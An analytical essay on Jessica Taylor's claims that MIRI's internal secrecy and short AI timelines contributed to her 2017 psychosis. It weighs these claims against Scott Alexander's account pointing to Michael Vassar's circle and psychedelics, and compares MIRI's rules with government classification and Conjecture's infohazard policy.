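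An employee in this position would suffer most if she could neither confirm the danger nor dismiss it. Taylor could have taken comfort in the hypothesis that MIRI was "not for real" and that the talk of dangerous knowledge was posturing. She says people systematically discouraged her from talking with those who believed this, which made it harder for her to take the hypothesis seriously. Soares is confident he never told anybody not to talk to someone. He did tell her he had little intellectual respect for some of the people she was talking to, usually adding that this needn't stop her. He admits that such a remark from an employer may have sounded like discouragement. Taylor had also written that he complained about one critic distracting his staff. Soares said the episode he remembered involved somebody else, and she added a note that she couldn't remember who had told her it was the critic.

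Taylor knew exactly what would be in the blog post about timelines, so she could judge the danger for herself. She thought it was slight and felt guilty anyway. Secret reasons therefore can't have been necessary for the guilt, though they would have made it harder to shake off when she couldn't judge the danger herself. Secrecy prevents researchers from checking their leaders' reasons, and because the stakes are enormous, even a small chance that the leaders are right seems like enough to justify obeying.

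### The exchange about designing an AGI

One of Taylor's examples is a conversation with Soares. As she first told it, he said that the pieces needed to make AGI were probably already out there and that someone just had to put them together. He wouldn't tell her how, because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out herself and said she could. Taylor had studied machine learning at Stanford, where she earned a master's degree, and had co-written a paper in the field. She thought the request was ridiculous, like being in a class where the final project was a workable AGI design, with no hints from the teacher or the other students.

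She did not believe Soares had such a design. She thought he was asking her to pretend, and that joining an inner ring required a show of knowledge "too dangerous to talk about". In *Occupational Infohazards* she points out that secret knowledge can be tested, as when mathematicians in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries won public contests with methods they kept to themselves. She says Soares and others didn't use their supposed knowledge to win bets or arguments, only to give an impression of superior understanding that counted against anyone who disagreed.

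Soares remembers the conversation differently. He believes Taylor was arguing that AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes, and he was trying to get her to accept that being confident about this required knowledge nobody seemed to have. In exasperation he said that, for all they knew, the missing insights were already in the published literature and only needed assembling, though he did not think this especially likely. He had also for years recommended that researchers open a text file every six months or so and try to write rough code for a safe AI, ignoring limits on computing power, to find out exactly where they were confused. He guesses that he once suggested this to Taylor in shorthand that she misunderstood. He told her that he had never believed her capable of creating a workable AGI design in 2017 and had never intentionally implied that he had one, and he apologized for the miscommunication.

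Taylor edited her post in response. Her summary had originally listed, among the ridiculous things she was told, "the claim that MIRI already knew about a working AGI design". It now describes an exchange that implied this. She also added notes saying that Soares had not meant to give the idea a high probability and had not expected either of them to succeed. But she maintained that her interpretation had been reasonable. She argued that people have always been able to produce AGI designs that don't work, so attempting one could support the claim that the pieces already existed only if the result worked.

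That argument assumes he offered the exercise as evidence for the remark. If the two were unrelated, as Soares suggests, the exercise was a way of finding gaps in one's understanding, and even a design that failed would serve that purpose. His version also removes an oddity that a commenter noticed in hers, which is that he would encourage an employee to discover a design that was too dangerous to describe.

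The corrected exchange no longer supports the claim that MIRI's leaders pretended to have a design, but it does suggest how such a misunderstanding could persist at an organization that keeps secrets. In most workplaces, an employee who thought her manager had just hinted that he could build a world-changing machine would ask him what he meant, or ask a colleague whether he was joking. Where people do keep dangerous results to themselves, such a hint sounds more plausible, and employees feel less free to ask about it. Taylor told Soares that she could have asked him to clarify more often, but that the stressful dynamics between them made it feel difficult. Secrecy may not have been the only obstacle, since Soares says there had been a communication barrier between them since the end of her time at MIRI.

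Taylor came to think that the most credible people around her might know something that could cause enormous harm. She had fantasies of a MIRI executive assassinating her. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she calls these fantasies paranoid and says she would have bet strongly against it happening. Secrecy and urgency both contribute to this kind of fear. A secret design would impress people even if nobody expected AGI for a century, but it becomes frightening if somebody might use it within a few years.

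### "Infohazard" and the circumstances of deaths

The last part of the argument is that people stretched the word "infohazard". In 2018 or 2019 an acquaintance, who did not speak for MIRI, had Taylor promise secrecy before telling her about the death of someone in the community, because the account contained an "infohazard". Taylor told a friend soon afterwards, felt she had done wrong, and asked the friend not to repeat it. The acquaintance later made the material public on their own blog. Taylor says she saw only in the week she was writing *Occupational Infohazards* that the word had served to hide the circumstances of a death.

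Taylor thinks the same could have happened to her. Someone who was there in the early days of her psychosis confirmed that if she had died, most of the relevant information would probably never have reached the internet. This person cited concern about reputations and the excuse that looking into the matter too closely might drive other people insane. Taylor believes such silence is dangerous because people can protect themselves by learning how someone in the same circle became ill and how they recovered.

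Taylor also says that executives discouraged her from revealing things that would hurt the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR, and that Salamon often became worried when a discussion might damage her own reputation or that of MIRI's leaders. Taylor doesn't say that Salamon called these things infohazards, though the word would fit in Bostrom's broad sense, since embarrassing facts cause harm. But if people use the same word for gossip and for information about deadly weapons, an awkward question about an institution can start to feel like a threat to the world.

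A commenter found nothing suspicious in the silence about deaths, arguing that most people dislike talking about suicide and that the person who had died was not a public figure. If anyone had concealed anything, the commenter added, it was the acquaintance's circle and not the people Taylor was criticizing. Taylor replied that the acquaintance was following the lead of community leaders, who had urged caution about spreading information that might do harm overall. She called the wider silence a passive, distributed conspiracy that directs attention away from important details. But outsiders would see the same silence if people were being tactful or had never heard about the deaths.

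This is probably the weakest part of her case against MIRI. The promise of secrecy came from someone outside the institute after her psychosis in 2017, so it can't have helped to cause that episode. It could explain why a community failed to learn from such episodes and so left other people at risk, but only if people withheld details that someone in danger would have recognized and acted on. Short timelines play little part, except that people who think the future of humanity is at stake will find it easier to justify keeping quiet.

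### What she does not claim

Taylor writes that she is mainly trying to trace causes, not assign blame. She lists more than twenty influences on her psychosis, including friends, colleagues, Carl Jung and Jesus Christ. Her "highly-uncertain guess" is that Soares and Yudkowsky each contributed more than the friend Alexander had named. But she thinks the structure of the situation was so important that it hardly makes sense to divide responsibility between individuals. She says Soares appears so often in *Occupational Infohazards* partly because he was her boss, and she doesn't think he behaved especially badly compared with others in authority.

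In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor says she doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google or academia, and has no reason to believe that either would have been better for her career or general intellectual wellbeing. She enjoyed the research and the company, learned a lot, and believes that working at MIRI was good for her career overall. She knows someone who rose high in Google's management and seems to her more traumatized than she is.

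This comparison is generous to MIRI, but it makes Taylor's argument harder to assess. Google's managers presumably don't worry that a blog post could end the world. If their jobs harm them just as badly, then a workplace can do this much damage without MIRI's kind of secrecy or urgency, and some of what hurt Taylor may have been ordinary office politics. She argues that either her problems at MIRI and CFAR were normal for professional work, in which case it is fair to say that such work regularly traumatizes people, or they were unusually severe, in which case MIRI and CFAR were worse for their employees than companies like Google. A commenter answered that the problems might have had causes outside her job. Taylor replied that she had still experienced them at MIRI, which is true but doesn't show that MIRI caused them.

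## The argument that other influences caused the harm

In October 2021 Scott Alexander argued, in a comment on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, that Taylor was blaming the wrong people. He accepted that several people in and around the rationalist community had become psychotic between 2017 and 2019, but he traced their breakdowns to Michael Vassar's circle of friends. Vassar had run MIRI long before and had since become a critic of it.

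### The circle around Vassar

Besides describing her own crisis, Taylor had said she knew of at least three other people immediately around MIRI and CFAR who had entered psychiatric institutions. At least one had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had done shorter-term work with it. Another person, who had attended CFAR events but worked for neither organization, became very paranoid and went to jail after attacking a mental health worker.

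Taylor granted that not all of these people had worked for MIRI or CFAR, but Alexander thought she was equivocating about the connection. He said that most of them, and maybe all, had been involved with either Vassar's circle or a splinter group around a blogger called Ziz. In his description, Vassar's friends believed that ordinary society was thoroughly corrupt and traumatizing, and tried to free themselves from it through difficult conversations and, at least sometimes, a lot of psychedelic drugs. They considered MIRI and CFAR just as corrupt, and recruited among people who knew those organizations. According to Alexander, the drugs and distrust brought many people close to psychosis, which their friends mostly saw as a success. Occasionally someone became fully psychotic, and the circle discouraged them from getting treatment because it thought psychiatrists were especially corrupt.

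This explanation has advantages over Taylor's. Psychedelics can bring on psychosis regardless of the effects of secrecy, and a person whose friends distrust psychiatry may well get help late. It also accounts for people who became ill without having worked under MIRI's rules. Another commenter remembered that people in the circle often brought up, unprompted, how bad involuntary commitment is, and that anyone who later became psychotic therefore already distrusted psychiatrists and whoever might call one. Alexander also found some support in Taylor's post, where she had written that psychosis need not be bad and could be a way of exploring new perceptions if the people around were supportive. He said that being a psychiatrist obviously biased him, but he thought this attitude was closely tied to the breakdowns.

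One commenter in the thread, who had spent a gap year in contact with the circle, supported him from experience, writing that Vassar "induced mental damage in me, partly through the way he speaks and acts". The commenter added that Vassar had taught them true things and that most of the damage to their social life and behaviour had other causes. They had also had a mental breakdown before meeting Vassar, after reading allegations about the rationalists while feverish and coming off an antidepressant. This is testimony that the circle could harm someone who had never worked at MIRI, but the person was already vulnerable.

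Alexander admitted he did not have hard evidence for all of his points. He did not think Vassar caused psychosis on purpose, and he noted that many smart people worked with Vassar without becoming psychotic. He saw no need to ostracize Vassar, except perhaps from situations full of especially vulnerable people. His main advice was to say no if Vassar or someone close to him offered drugs along with an explanation of why the world is corrupt.

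After speaking to Vassar, who disagreed with his assessment, Alexander added an update. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017, all in one broad part of the rationalist social network. That part included many trans women, many mathematically minded people and some people whom Vassar had influenced, though Vassar may not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that other people spread. Vassar denied this, and the two were still trying to work out who had become ill first and how the problems had spread.

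Alexander concedes a lot in the update. In his original comment, he alleges that Vassar and his friends pushed drugs and distrust on particular people. In the update, he suspects only that some of Vassar's ideas reached those people, possibly through others. This claim is harder to disprove, because almost anyone in the community could have picked up one of Vassar's ideas secondhand, including people who knew it only as something MIRI's leaders complained about.

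### How readers responded

Taylor's post had a score above 200 on LessWrong before Alexander commented. When she published *Occupational Infohazards* two months later, the post's score had dropped to 61, and his comment had a score of 382. She took this to mean that readers thought he had discredited her.

She was probably right about that, but the votes show only how readers reacted, and few readers could have known what happened in Taylor's house in October 2017. A single score also mixes agreement with gratitude for new information. LessWrong's staff tried to fix this by letting readers vote on the two separately under her second post.

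Taylor reports that Yudkowsky and others considered her omission a large oversight, to the point of being misleading. The complaint is partly fair. Her first post did say that she had taken psychedelics, and it named Vassar as someone she was collaborating with at the time. But it mentioned him mainly to describe Salamon's objections to him, and never as a possible influence on her breakdown. Readers deciding how much to blame MIRI would want to know that she was also close to some of its harshest critics. Leaving this out makes her first post a worse guide to the causes, but it doesn't show that Alexander had found the right one.

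### Replies from Taylor and others who had been ill

In *Occupational Infohazards* Taylor responded to the comment point by point. She said she had started taking psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, partly because other friends had suggested it. One of these friends, who taught at CFAR events but wasn't on its staff, had told her something like "CFAR can't legally recommend that you try" a certain drug, "but...", and she couldn't remember the rest. This is weak evidence about CFAR, but it suggests that people outside Vassar's circle used psychedelics too.

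On distrust, she said she had already sensed that people around her were behaving harmfully before she discussed it with Vassar. She also thought that MIRI's leaders, who by her account saw their rivals as beyond persuasion, had a darker view of the world than he did. Vassar thought infighting made institutions unlikely to coordinate well enough to do harm on the scale MIRI feared, and he encouraged her to try to understand people who seemed destructive. But his view could still have isolated her more than theirs, because he applied it to MIRI as well as its rivals, which gave her reasons to distrust the people she saw every day.

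Taylor's answer about psychiatric care is stronger. She says that after the week at home her friends decided, in communication with Vassar, to send her to a psychiatric institution. When a commenter asked whether Vassar had taken part in the decision, she replied that she believed he was in the group chat where it was made, but wasn't sure. She had spoken to him for less than an hour that week. He suggested a medication to help her sleep, which she says intensified the psychosis in a way he might have predicted if he had thought more carefully. The commenter pointed out that this made Vassar a direct cause of her getting worse, which is awkward in a post that mostly defends him. But he made the suggestion after she was already psychotic, so it can't explain why she became psychotic.

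Zack Davis, a friend of Taylor's who had been psychotic in February 2017, wrote that Vassar had nothing to do with causing his psychosis. Vassar had occasionally recommended cannabis and psilocybin to him, but he had always refused. Vassar also visited him in the psychiatric ward, which Davis found incredibly helpful. While he was ill, Davis had said that Vassar got him out of the ward, but he later corrected this, as the hospital had discharged him normally. Alexander disagreed that the circle had been harmless to Davis. When Davis had some less serious trouble in 2019, Alexander had emailed its members to accuse them of making things worse and to ask them to leave Davis alone for a while.

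Davis also supplied a message that Vassar sent him on 9 October 2017, asking to compare his experience with Taylor's. "We really don't want this happening so frequently," Vassar wrote. This is good evidence against the claim that he regarded full psychosis as a success. It also suggests that he had noticed several breakdowns among people he knew four years before Alexander's comment.

Two other people who had been psychotic replied in the thread. One said that very casual drug use, for which even Vassar had chided her, had contributed most. The other said that Vassar had been central to his delusions but was only a medium-sized part of what happened, and that extreme physical and mental stress mattered a great deal. He had talked with Vassar very little and knew his ideas mostly through other people. If Vassar's place in this man's delusions is weak evidence that Vassar caused them, then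 the AI hells in Taylor's delusions are also weak evidence that MIRI caused hers.

Members of Leverage had feared that people could plant harmful "mental objects" in one another. Taylor objected that readers of the thread found this absurd, yet many of them seemed willing to believe that Vassar could make people psychotic by talking to them. Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward" and compared Vassar's alleged influence to emotionally abusive relationships, which can also look from the outside like mostly conversation. Another commenter thought that people might differ so much in their power to harm others that it would be sensible to worry about one person in ten thousand but silly to worry about almost anyone else.

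A persuasive friend who recommends drugs and argues that your colleagues are corrupt could do a lot of harm by ordinary means, so Alexander doesn't need to credit Vassar with strange powers. Taylor also can't press the objection about such powers too hard, because her own case depends on the idea that warnings and remarks at work helped make her ill.

### Were there more cases than one would expect?

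Taylor and Alexander both assume that the number of breakdowns was unusual, which a rough calculation can test. The expected number of new cases is the number of people times the number of years times the yearly incidence of psychotic disorders. Population studies typically find roughly 20 to 30 new cases per 100,000 people a year. Rates are higher among young adults and in many cities, so it makes sense to try a much higher figure too.

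For example, if the circle contained 500 people over the three years from 2017 to 2019, that would be 1,500 person-years. At 30 cases per 100,000 person-years, one would expect 0.45 cases, or about one every six or seven years. The table repeats this calculation for several group sizes, all of them guesses.

| Group | Years | Expected at 30 per 100,000 | Expected at 100 per 100,000 | Cases Taylor mentions |
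|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 current and former MIRI staff | 5 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Close circle of 150 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 5 |
| Wider circle of 500 | 3 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Whole local community of 2,000 | 3 | 1.8 | 6 | 5 |

The five cases are Taylor, the three people who entered institutions and the person who went to jail. The count for MIRI staff consists of Taylor and two other former employees who, she had heard, became psychotic between 2017 and 2021. One of those two may also be among the five, so the counts can't be added.

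Five cases is far more than one would expect in a group of 150, even at the higher rate. In a community of 2,000, the higher rate predicts six, so five would not be unusual. But 2,000 is probably the wrong comparison, because Taylor was counting people immediately around MIRI and CFAR and would presumably have missed some cases in a population that large.

Her count also may not match what the population studies measure. She says three people were institutionalized, but they may not have been psychotic, since people also enter psychiatric hospitals with severe depression. Davis thought one of the breaks people were referring to was probably his. If he was one of the three and the other two had some other illness, the total drops to three. At the lower rate, a circle of 500 would then produce that many by chance in roughly one out of 90 such periods. Incidence figures normally count only first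 episodes, and some leave out psychoses caused by drugs, so any group that takes a lot of psychedelics would look worse than the benchmark.

Taylor began with breakdowns she knew about and then described the circle they belonged to. Drawing the boundary after seeing the cases can make a cluster look denser than it is. But people often hide a psychotic episode from acquaintances, so she may have missed some cases, even close by. The excess of cases is probably real, because it is large for any small circle, but its size is very uncertain.

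An unusually high number of psychosis cases wouldn't show what had caused them. MIRI's secrecy, conversations with Vassar and widespread drug use would each produce extra cases, and so would a community that attracted people who were already prone to psychosis. Davis suspected a similar selection effect in Vassar's friendships. Vassar had once told him that he specifically sought out people high in "psychoticism", a trait in the psychologist Hans Eysenck's theory of personality. MIRI may also have selected vulnerable people through its hiring. Taylor guesses that it wouldn't have hired her if she had been the type to trust her own judgment over an organization's.

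Vassar might also have been present around breakdowns because he was trying to help. A commenter on *Occupational Infohazards* had seen him get involved in a fair number of similar situations that didn't become disasters. The commenter wrote that nobody hears about those cases, but that someone who repeatedly helps friends in crisis will eventually be associated with a bad outcome. This can't explain any drugs he recommended beforehand, but it makes his presence weaker evidence that he was responsible.

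### How both explanations could be true

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "cause" in different senses. A breakdown would not have happened without a necessary cause. A contributing cause makes a breakdown more likely or more severe, while a triggering cause sets it off at a particular moment.

The most likely trigger of Taylor's psychosis is the psychedelic trip and the three sleepless nights that followed. She says that lost sleep is a common cause of psychosis and was relevant to hers. After the first bad night she went to a family gathering anyway, partly to practise being brave, and then lost another night's sleep. All of this could have happened without a secrecy policy. But months of fear that she was dangerous, with few colleagues she could talk to, might have left her less able to withstand the trip and the exhaustion. Her many conversations with Vassar and his friends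 during those months could also have contributed.

Nobody can say whether any of these influences was necessary for the harm, because nobody knows what would have happened if Taylor had taken the same drug while working at Google, or had stayed at MIRI and never taken it.

Alexander ended up with a modest version of his theory, that Vassar is very good at spotting people on the verge of psychosis and then suggests that they take drugs. This does not explain what brought them to the verge, and for someone at MIRI, the job could be part of the cause.

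Another commenter suggested how the two influences might combine. The commenter thought many rationalists believed they were good people because they worked on AI alignment or effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. Vassar argued persuasively that the organizations doing this work were failing. Someone who accepted both ideas could easily conclude that they were evil, which is how several people who had been ill described themselves. On this theory, people at MIRI came to see the moral stakes as enormous, and Vassar's arguments then made them doubt that they were on the right side. If this theory is right, those who broke down should have seen themselves unusually strongly as people saving the world, but no one has checked whether they did.

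### What would tell them apart

The timing of Taylor's symptoms does little to show whether secrecy or Vassar's influence caused the harm. If secrecy caused it, she should have become worse once MIRI began closing its research in early 2017, and perhaps better after she left. Her earlier symptoms fit the first prediction, but her psychosis began three or four months after she left, which fits the second badly. If Vassar caused it, she should have become worse as she grew closer to him. She grew closer to him in 2017 too, when she thought he was giving her more useful information than anyone else. Both influences were strong in the same year, and she never gives the dates needed to separate their effects.

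Cases among MIRI staff who had little to do with Vassar are more informative. Taylor says that neither of the two former employees she had heard about was talking significantly with Vassar or Ziz. If she is right, this is a serious problem for the claim that most or all of the breakdowns came from those circles. But her account is second-hand, and she doesn't say when the two became ill, whether they were still at MIRI at the time, which secrecy rules applied to them, or whether they used drugs. At most, the two cases show that a former MIRI employee could become psychotic without significant contact with Vassar, and they don't show that secrecy was involved.

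Alexander's argument is stronger for people who became ill without having worked at MIRI, since its rules for staff can't have affected them directly. Taylor could answer, correctly, that MIRI's ideas about AI reached far beyond its staff, but that would blame the community's beliefs rather than the institute's policy. *A Vermont border agent's death was the latest violence* links Ziz's group to repeated violence, but this is poor evidence about MIRI's secrecy, because the group had broken away from the community and violence years later could have had many other causes.

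Taylor says that most people around MIRI and CFAR did not have psychotic breaks, and Alexander says much the same about Vassar's collaborators. Neither observation rules out a harmful influence, because psychedelics also raise the risk of psychosis for some people even though most who take them don't become psychotic.

To separate the effect of MIRI's secrecy from Vassar's influence, one would have to compare how often people became ill in four groups: MIRI staff who were close to Vassar, MIRI staff who weren't, friends of Vassar who never worked at MIRI, and people in the same community who were neither. If secrecy mattered, MIRI staff should have become ill more often than other people who had the same amount of contact with Vassar and took similar drugs. Nobody in the threads attempted this comparison. It might not have been conclusive anyway, because in a group of perhaps fifteen people,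 a single breakdown would raise the rate from zero to almost 7 per cent.

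## What researchers were told not to discuss, and how that compares with other secrecy rules

Taylor's memory is the main evidence that in 2017 MIRI kept researchers' work secret from one another as well as from the public. She recalls that researchers were not to ask each other about their projects and had to go to an executive instead. Soares recalls a looser arrangement that began with researchers' own requests. Neither quotes a written version of the rules.

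### Two memories of the rule

In December 2021 Soares wrote that the discussion started because various researchers wanted to do closed research, and everyone then had to work out how much of it was private. A project's leader could keep its results and direction private. The list of participants was harder, because the members of one project might be happy to be named, but naming them could undermine another project, possibly one that did not exist yet, whose members wanted to stay hidden. Soares remembers at least one conversation in which he tried to get a group of researchers to stop circling these questions "like moths to a flame" and go back to their research, telling them something like "come to me if you're having trouble".

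Taylor replied in the *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* thread that even if the motive came from other researchers, she specifically remembered hearing about the policy at a meeting "in a top-down fashion". She thought it was bad enough to complain about, and said MIRI might have changed it afterwards. She acknowledged that not everyone remembered the policy, but added that Yudkowsky had not disputed in a recent conversation that it had been the policy at some point. This is weak confirmation, because she is reporting only that he didn't object, and he may have let the point pass to talk about something else.

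The two accounts can probably be reconciled. If researchers couldn't agree on whether naming collaborators was unfair to more secretive projects, they could have ended the argument cautiously by having nobody ask and sending anyone with a problem to Soares. People who had sat through the argument might remember this as a stopgap, while someone who mainly noticed the result might remember it as an order. This is a guess, but it doesn't require anyone to be lying. In October, Soares wrote that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. He also endorsed a comment by a user called orthonormal as "more-or-less matching" his own recollections, though he did not mention the rule himself until December.

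Taylor and Soares agree that MIRI had closed projects, that its researchers discussed how much to hide even from each other, and that people were supposed to take at least some questions to an executive. They disagree about whether management imposed the rule and what the executive's role was. Taylor describes a go-between who would put people with similar projects in touch, which would have made ordinary scientific contact depend on him. Soares describes an offer to help people who had got stuck.

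An email announcing the rule, or dated notes from the meeting, would show what the rule said and who issued it. A later version would show whether MIRI changed the rule after Taylor complained. There may be no signed agreement. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor says nobody pressured her to sign a nondisclosure agreement, although MIRI had pressed its members to sign one years earlier as part of a legal dispute.

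### How reliable are Taylor's paraphrases?

One commenter in the December thread said that Taylor had badly mischaracterized their words twice in a row. Quoting her description of the meeting, they said they would now assume that any summary of hers was more than 50 per cent likely to misrepresent what the speaker meant. Part of their reason was that Taylor mostly passes on remarks she found surprising or objectionable, which people are especially likely to have misunderstood. The commenter suggested that she replace "she said X" with "she said things which I interpreted to mean X".

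Taylor had already conceded some of this in the message the commenter was answering. She wrote that nobody's memory is perfect and that she had got one fact wrong elsewhere by filling it in from other details. But she said she couldn't know what someone "really means", only what they say and how one would most reasonably interpret it. She was fairly careful about the rule itself, writing that she "must have been interpreting something this way" because she remembers contesting it. If that memory is right, she believed at the time that the rule existed and did not reconstruct it years later. She could still have misunderstood, but if there was no such rule, the natural response to her objection was to tell her so, and she doesn't report that anyone did.

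Soares's October reply shows how Taylor's paraphrases could go wrong. Taylor had written that Soares often talked about the need for a plan to avert the danger from AI, for instance that "we" must use AI-designed nanotechnology to create a human emulation, a working copy of a person's mind. Soares said that he would have called this his current best concrete idea, that he wasn't especially confident in it, and that by "we" he meant humanity, not MIRI. Taylor replied that she had offered the plan only as an example and hadn't meant that MIRI had to carry it out. Her paraphrase had the right subject but made a tentative idea sound like a requirement. If the same thing happened with the secrecy rule, a statement that researchers needn't say what they were working on could have become an instruction not to ask.

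Taylor and Soares had a similar dispute about accusations of bad faith. Taylor understood Soares to be discouraging people from talking about dishonesty they thought they saw in others. He said he had meant that such accusations were usually mistaken, and that making them confrontationally could become self-fulfilling and use up trust the whole community relied on. Taylor quoted a passage in which he said that attacking people's intentions damages this trust even when their intentions are bad. She was right that his argument concerned the consequences of making accusations as well as their truth. But in the same passage he accepted that the damage is often worth it to stop someone malicious. Soares was giving a reason for restraint, but an employee could fairly easily hear it as an instruction from her boss.

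### Would "I'm on a secret project" have been enough?

Taylor accepts some secrecy between colleagues and thinks it could be reasonable to hide even which secret projects exist. But she argues that the rule against asking added almost nothing to this. If MIRI had let people ask, anyone on a closed project could have replied that they were working on something secret and couldn't say what, and the colleague would have learned nothing about the ideas. The ban additionally hid only who was on a secret project at the time, and Taylor thinks nobody could derive insights about AI from that to any significant degree. Someone who wanted such insights would do better to read AI papers than to work out which people had started keeping secrets at the same time.

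She concludes that her alternative "strictly dominated" the rule. In decision theory, one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Her alternative protects the ideas equally well and makes it easier to work together, but it is worse at hiding who is involved. It therefore dominates the rule only if hiding who is involved has no value.

Soares's account suggests that some people thought it was useful to hide the fact that someone had a secret project, and they could have been right. If three of ten researchers were known for their interest in the same branch of logic, and all three said in the same month that they had a secret project, their colleagues could guess roughly what it was about. This would be easier at a small institute, where everyone knows everyone else's interests, than at a large company.

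Outsiders have made useful guesses of this sort before. In 1940 American physicists decided to stop publishing papers on nuclear fission. According to *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), a Soviet scientist, G. N. Flyorov, deduced from this silence that there was an Anglo-American bomb project, and his deduction arguably did most to persuade the Soviet Union to pursue a bomb too. But Flyorov inferred that a secret project existed, whereas MIRI did not hide that it was doing closed research. The rule about colleagues could hide only who was doing it. Revealing the names would matter only if a colleague guessed the topic from them and the guess then reached someone able to use it.

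Flyorov's inference also implies that people who say nothing about their work give themselves away if those on open projects talk freely. A ban on asking therefore hides the three logicians only if the other seven also keep quiet about their work. In 21 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten, neither person has a secret. A strict ban would still stop those pairs from asking each other about their research, so that people outside the project couldn't identify the three. That seems worthwhile only if the three names would reveal a lot.

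Another commenter offered a different defence: they had the sense that many MIRI researchers preferred this much secrecy because it was simple. A conscientious person may find it tiring to keep track of exactly how much they are allowed to say, and easier to say nothing. Taylor replied that the policy was mandatory. This is a good answer, because researchers who prefer silence can stay silent without anyone forbidding their colleagues to ask, and "I can't talk about it" is easy to remember. Still, the suggestion helps explain why some researchers might have wanted a stricter rule than was needed to protect the secrets.

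Organizations have also commonly adopted security rules before they had much to protect, and one commenter thought MIRI could sensibly have done the same. Once a group knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late or too risky to start designing a policy, whereas an early policy leaves time to fix its faults. This is a reason to have had some rule in 2017, but Taylor's alternative would have worked equally well.

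Her argument about motives is weaker. Because the rule suited its stated purpose so poorly, she infers that it had another, such as dominating people by isolating them from each other. She allows that this motive might be collective, with people copying one another, and need not serve anyone in particular. Soares's description suggests a more ordinary cause. A group that can't agree on how much to hide may defer to its most cautious member, or in this case to a project that might not exist. People make many bad rules this way without wanting to control anyone.

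At least one later MIRI researcher was open about working on secret projects. Edward Kmett, a programmer who joined after Taylor had left, wrote publicly that he sometimes helps "behind the curtain" when one of MIRI's projects is close to his experience. He doesn't name the projects, so this is roughly what Taylor's alternative would permit. But he explains that some of what he wants to do needs a lot of outside feedback, and a researcher who worked only on closed projects may have had less freedom.

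### Government clearances

Trying to keep secrets inside the organization seemed "nuts" to Zack Davis. He argued that if people who take the alignment problem seriously are to have an edge over everyone else, they should be able to talk to each other without asking an authority for permission. Another commenter answered that even trustworthy people have a small chance of slipping up, so armies, intelligence agencies and careful computer administrators give each person access only to what their work requires. Dividing up secrets this way, the commenter said, doesn't mean sorting colleagues into trustworthy and untrustworthy ones. Davis thanked the commenter and said he hadn't given much careful thought to organizational design.

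A different commenter said MIRI's rule sounded normal to anyone who works with classified material. People with security clearances often can't discuss a project even with others in the same small group. They can't admit that some projects exist, and they must not mention certain ordinary words in connection with each other. But the commenter had no idea how MIRI had implemented its secrecy, and said whether such a rule was reasonable depended heavily on the implementation.

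MIRI's rule, as Taylor remembers it, compares badly with American government classification in how it was implemented. American officials with a clearance receive a briefing and sign a nondisclosure agreement before they see classified material. Documents carry markings that show how secret they are, and officials who are unsure about something can ask someone whose job is to know. The executive order that governed classification in 2017 let people with access to a secret challenge its classification, first within their own agency and then before an interagency panel. It also forbade officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Officials sometimes break these rules, but an employee can at least point to them, whereas Taylor describes only an executive to talk to at MIRI.

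Governments may be a worse model for supporting people who keep secrets. One commenter assumed that military and intelligence organizations have therapists with whom employees can discuss classified work, and thought MIRI's arrangement was flawed if staff could confide only in a superior. Others doubted that clearances worked that well in practice. One, who had done classified work at an American company, got the strong impression that the security office would report any mental health or financial trouble to the military, which might then revoke the person's clearance. That would give employees a reason to hide problems until they became serious. This commenter had not seen it happen to a close colleague and said the impression could be wrong.

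### Conjecture's written policy

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* is a closer comparison, because Conjecture was also a small AI safety organization worried about capabilities spillover. The company, led by Connor Leahy, published the policy on 29 July 2022, about nine months after Taylor's first post. Yudkowsky and Hubinger were among the outsiders who gave feedback on it.

Conjecture justified secrecy between colleagues with a calculation. If each person has a probability *p* of keeping all the company's secrets, independently of the others, then *n* people will all keep them with probability *pⁿ*. For 30 people, this is 21 per cent if each is 95 per cent reliable, 74 per cent if each is 99 per cent reliable, and 4 per cent if each is 90 per cent reliable. Telling only five of the 95 per cent reliable people would raise the figure from 21 to 77 per cent. This is a good reason to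 limit how many people know a dangerous idea, but not a reason to hide who they are.

The policy has three levels. People may share "secret" information only with individuals on a written list, and "private" information only with particular groups, which may include other alignment organizations. They may share "public" information with anyone. Each secret or private project has an access document that records who knows about it and which details they can discuss more widely. Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", has access to every project. He and the project's leader choose its level when it begins. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy has to justify refusing.

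Releasing information is much harder. A secret project becomes private only if all its members and the coordinator agree. To make private information public, all the members must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Hubinger, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth as these outsiders. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), another version on the company's website, keeps the requirement but names nobody. Outside review of this kind partly answers Taylor's complaint that nobody could check MIRI's reasons for secrecy. But Conjecture consults the outsiders only when it wants to publish, so they would never see a project that its members preferred to keep secret. Because secrets are easier to create than to release, they will tend to accumulate, although Conjecture itself warns that secrets become harder to keep as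 their number grows.

The policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards AGI. Conjecture states that it does not apply to "PR hazards, reputational hazards, etc." An employee could therefore criticize the company's management without breaking the policy, although another agreement might still restrict them. The exclusion also makes it harder to pass off a threat to an organization's "brand" as a danger to the world. Taylor attributes worries about "brand" to executives around MIRI and CFAR.

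Conjecture's rule on admitting to secrets comes close to Taylor's alternative. Employees may say that they are working on secret projects, "but nothing more". The company still prefers that people who don't need to know never learn how many secret projects exist or who works on them. It advises employees that talking about other work is usually easier and safer than implying that they are keeping secrets. If someone asks directly, though, they should say openly that they are following a policy of hiding things and explain why.

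One of Conjecture's worked examples shows a way to keep participant lists secret. If a researcher from another organization asks what people at Conjecture are working on, an employee may reply that there are secret projects they don't discuss, even if they are not on any of them. Since every employee can give this answer, it doesn't identify anyone. MIRI could have done the same among its own staff by letting everyone decline to say what they were working on, whether or not it was secret. People could still have asked, and those with nothing to hide could still have answered. This hides a little less than universal silence, since someone who always declines will eventually attract attention, but it is much less of a burden on staff.

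| | What is covered | Who decides | May people admit to having a secret? | How to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
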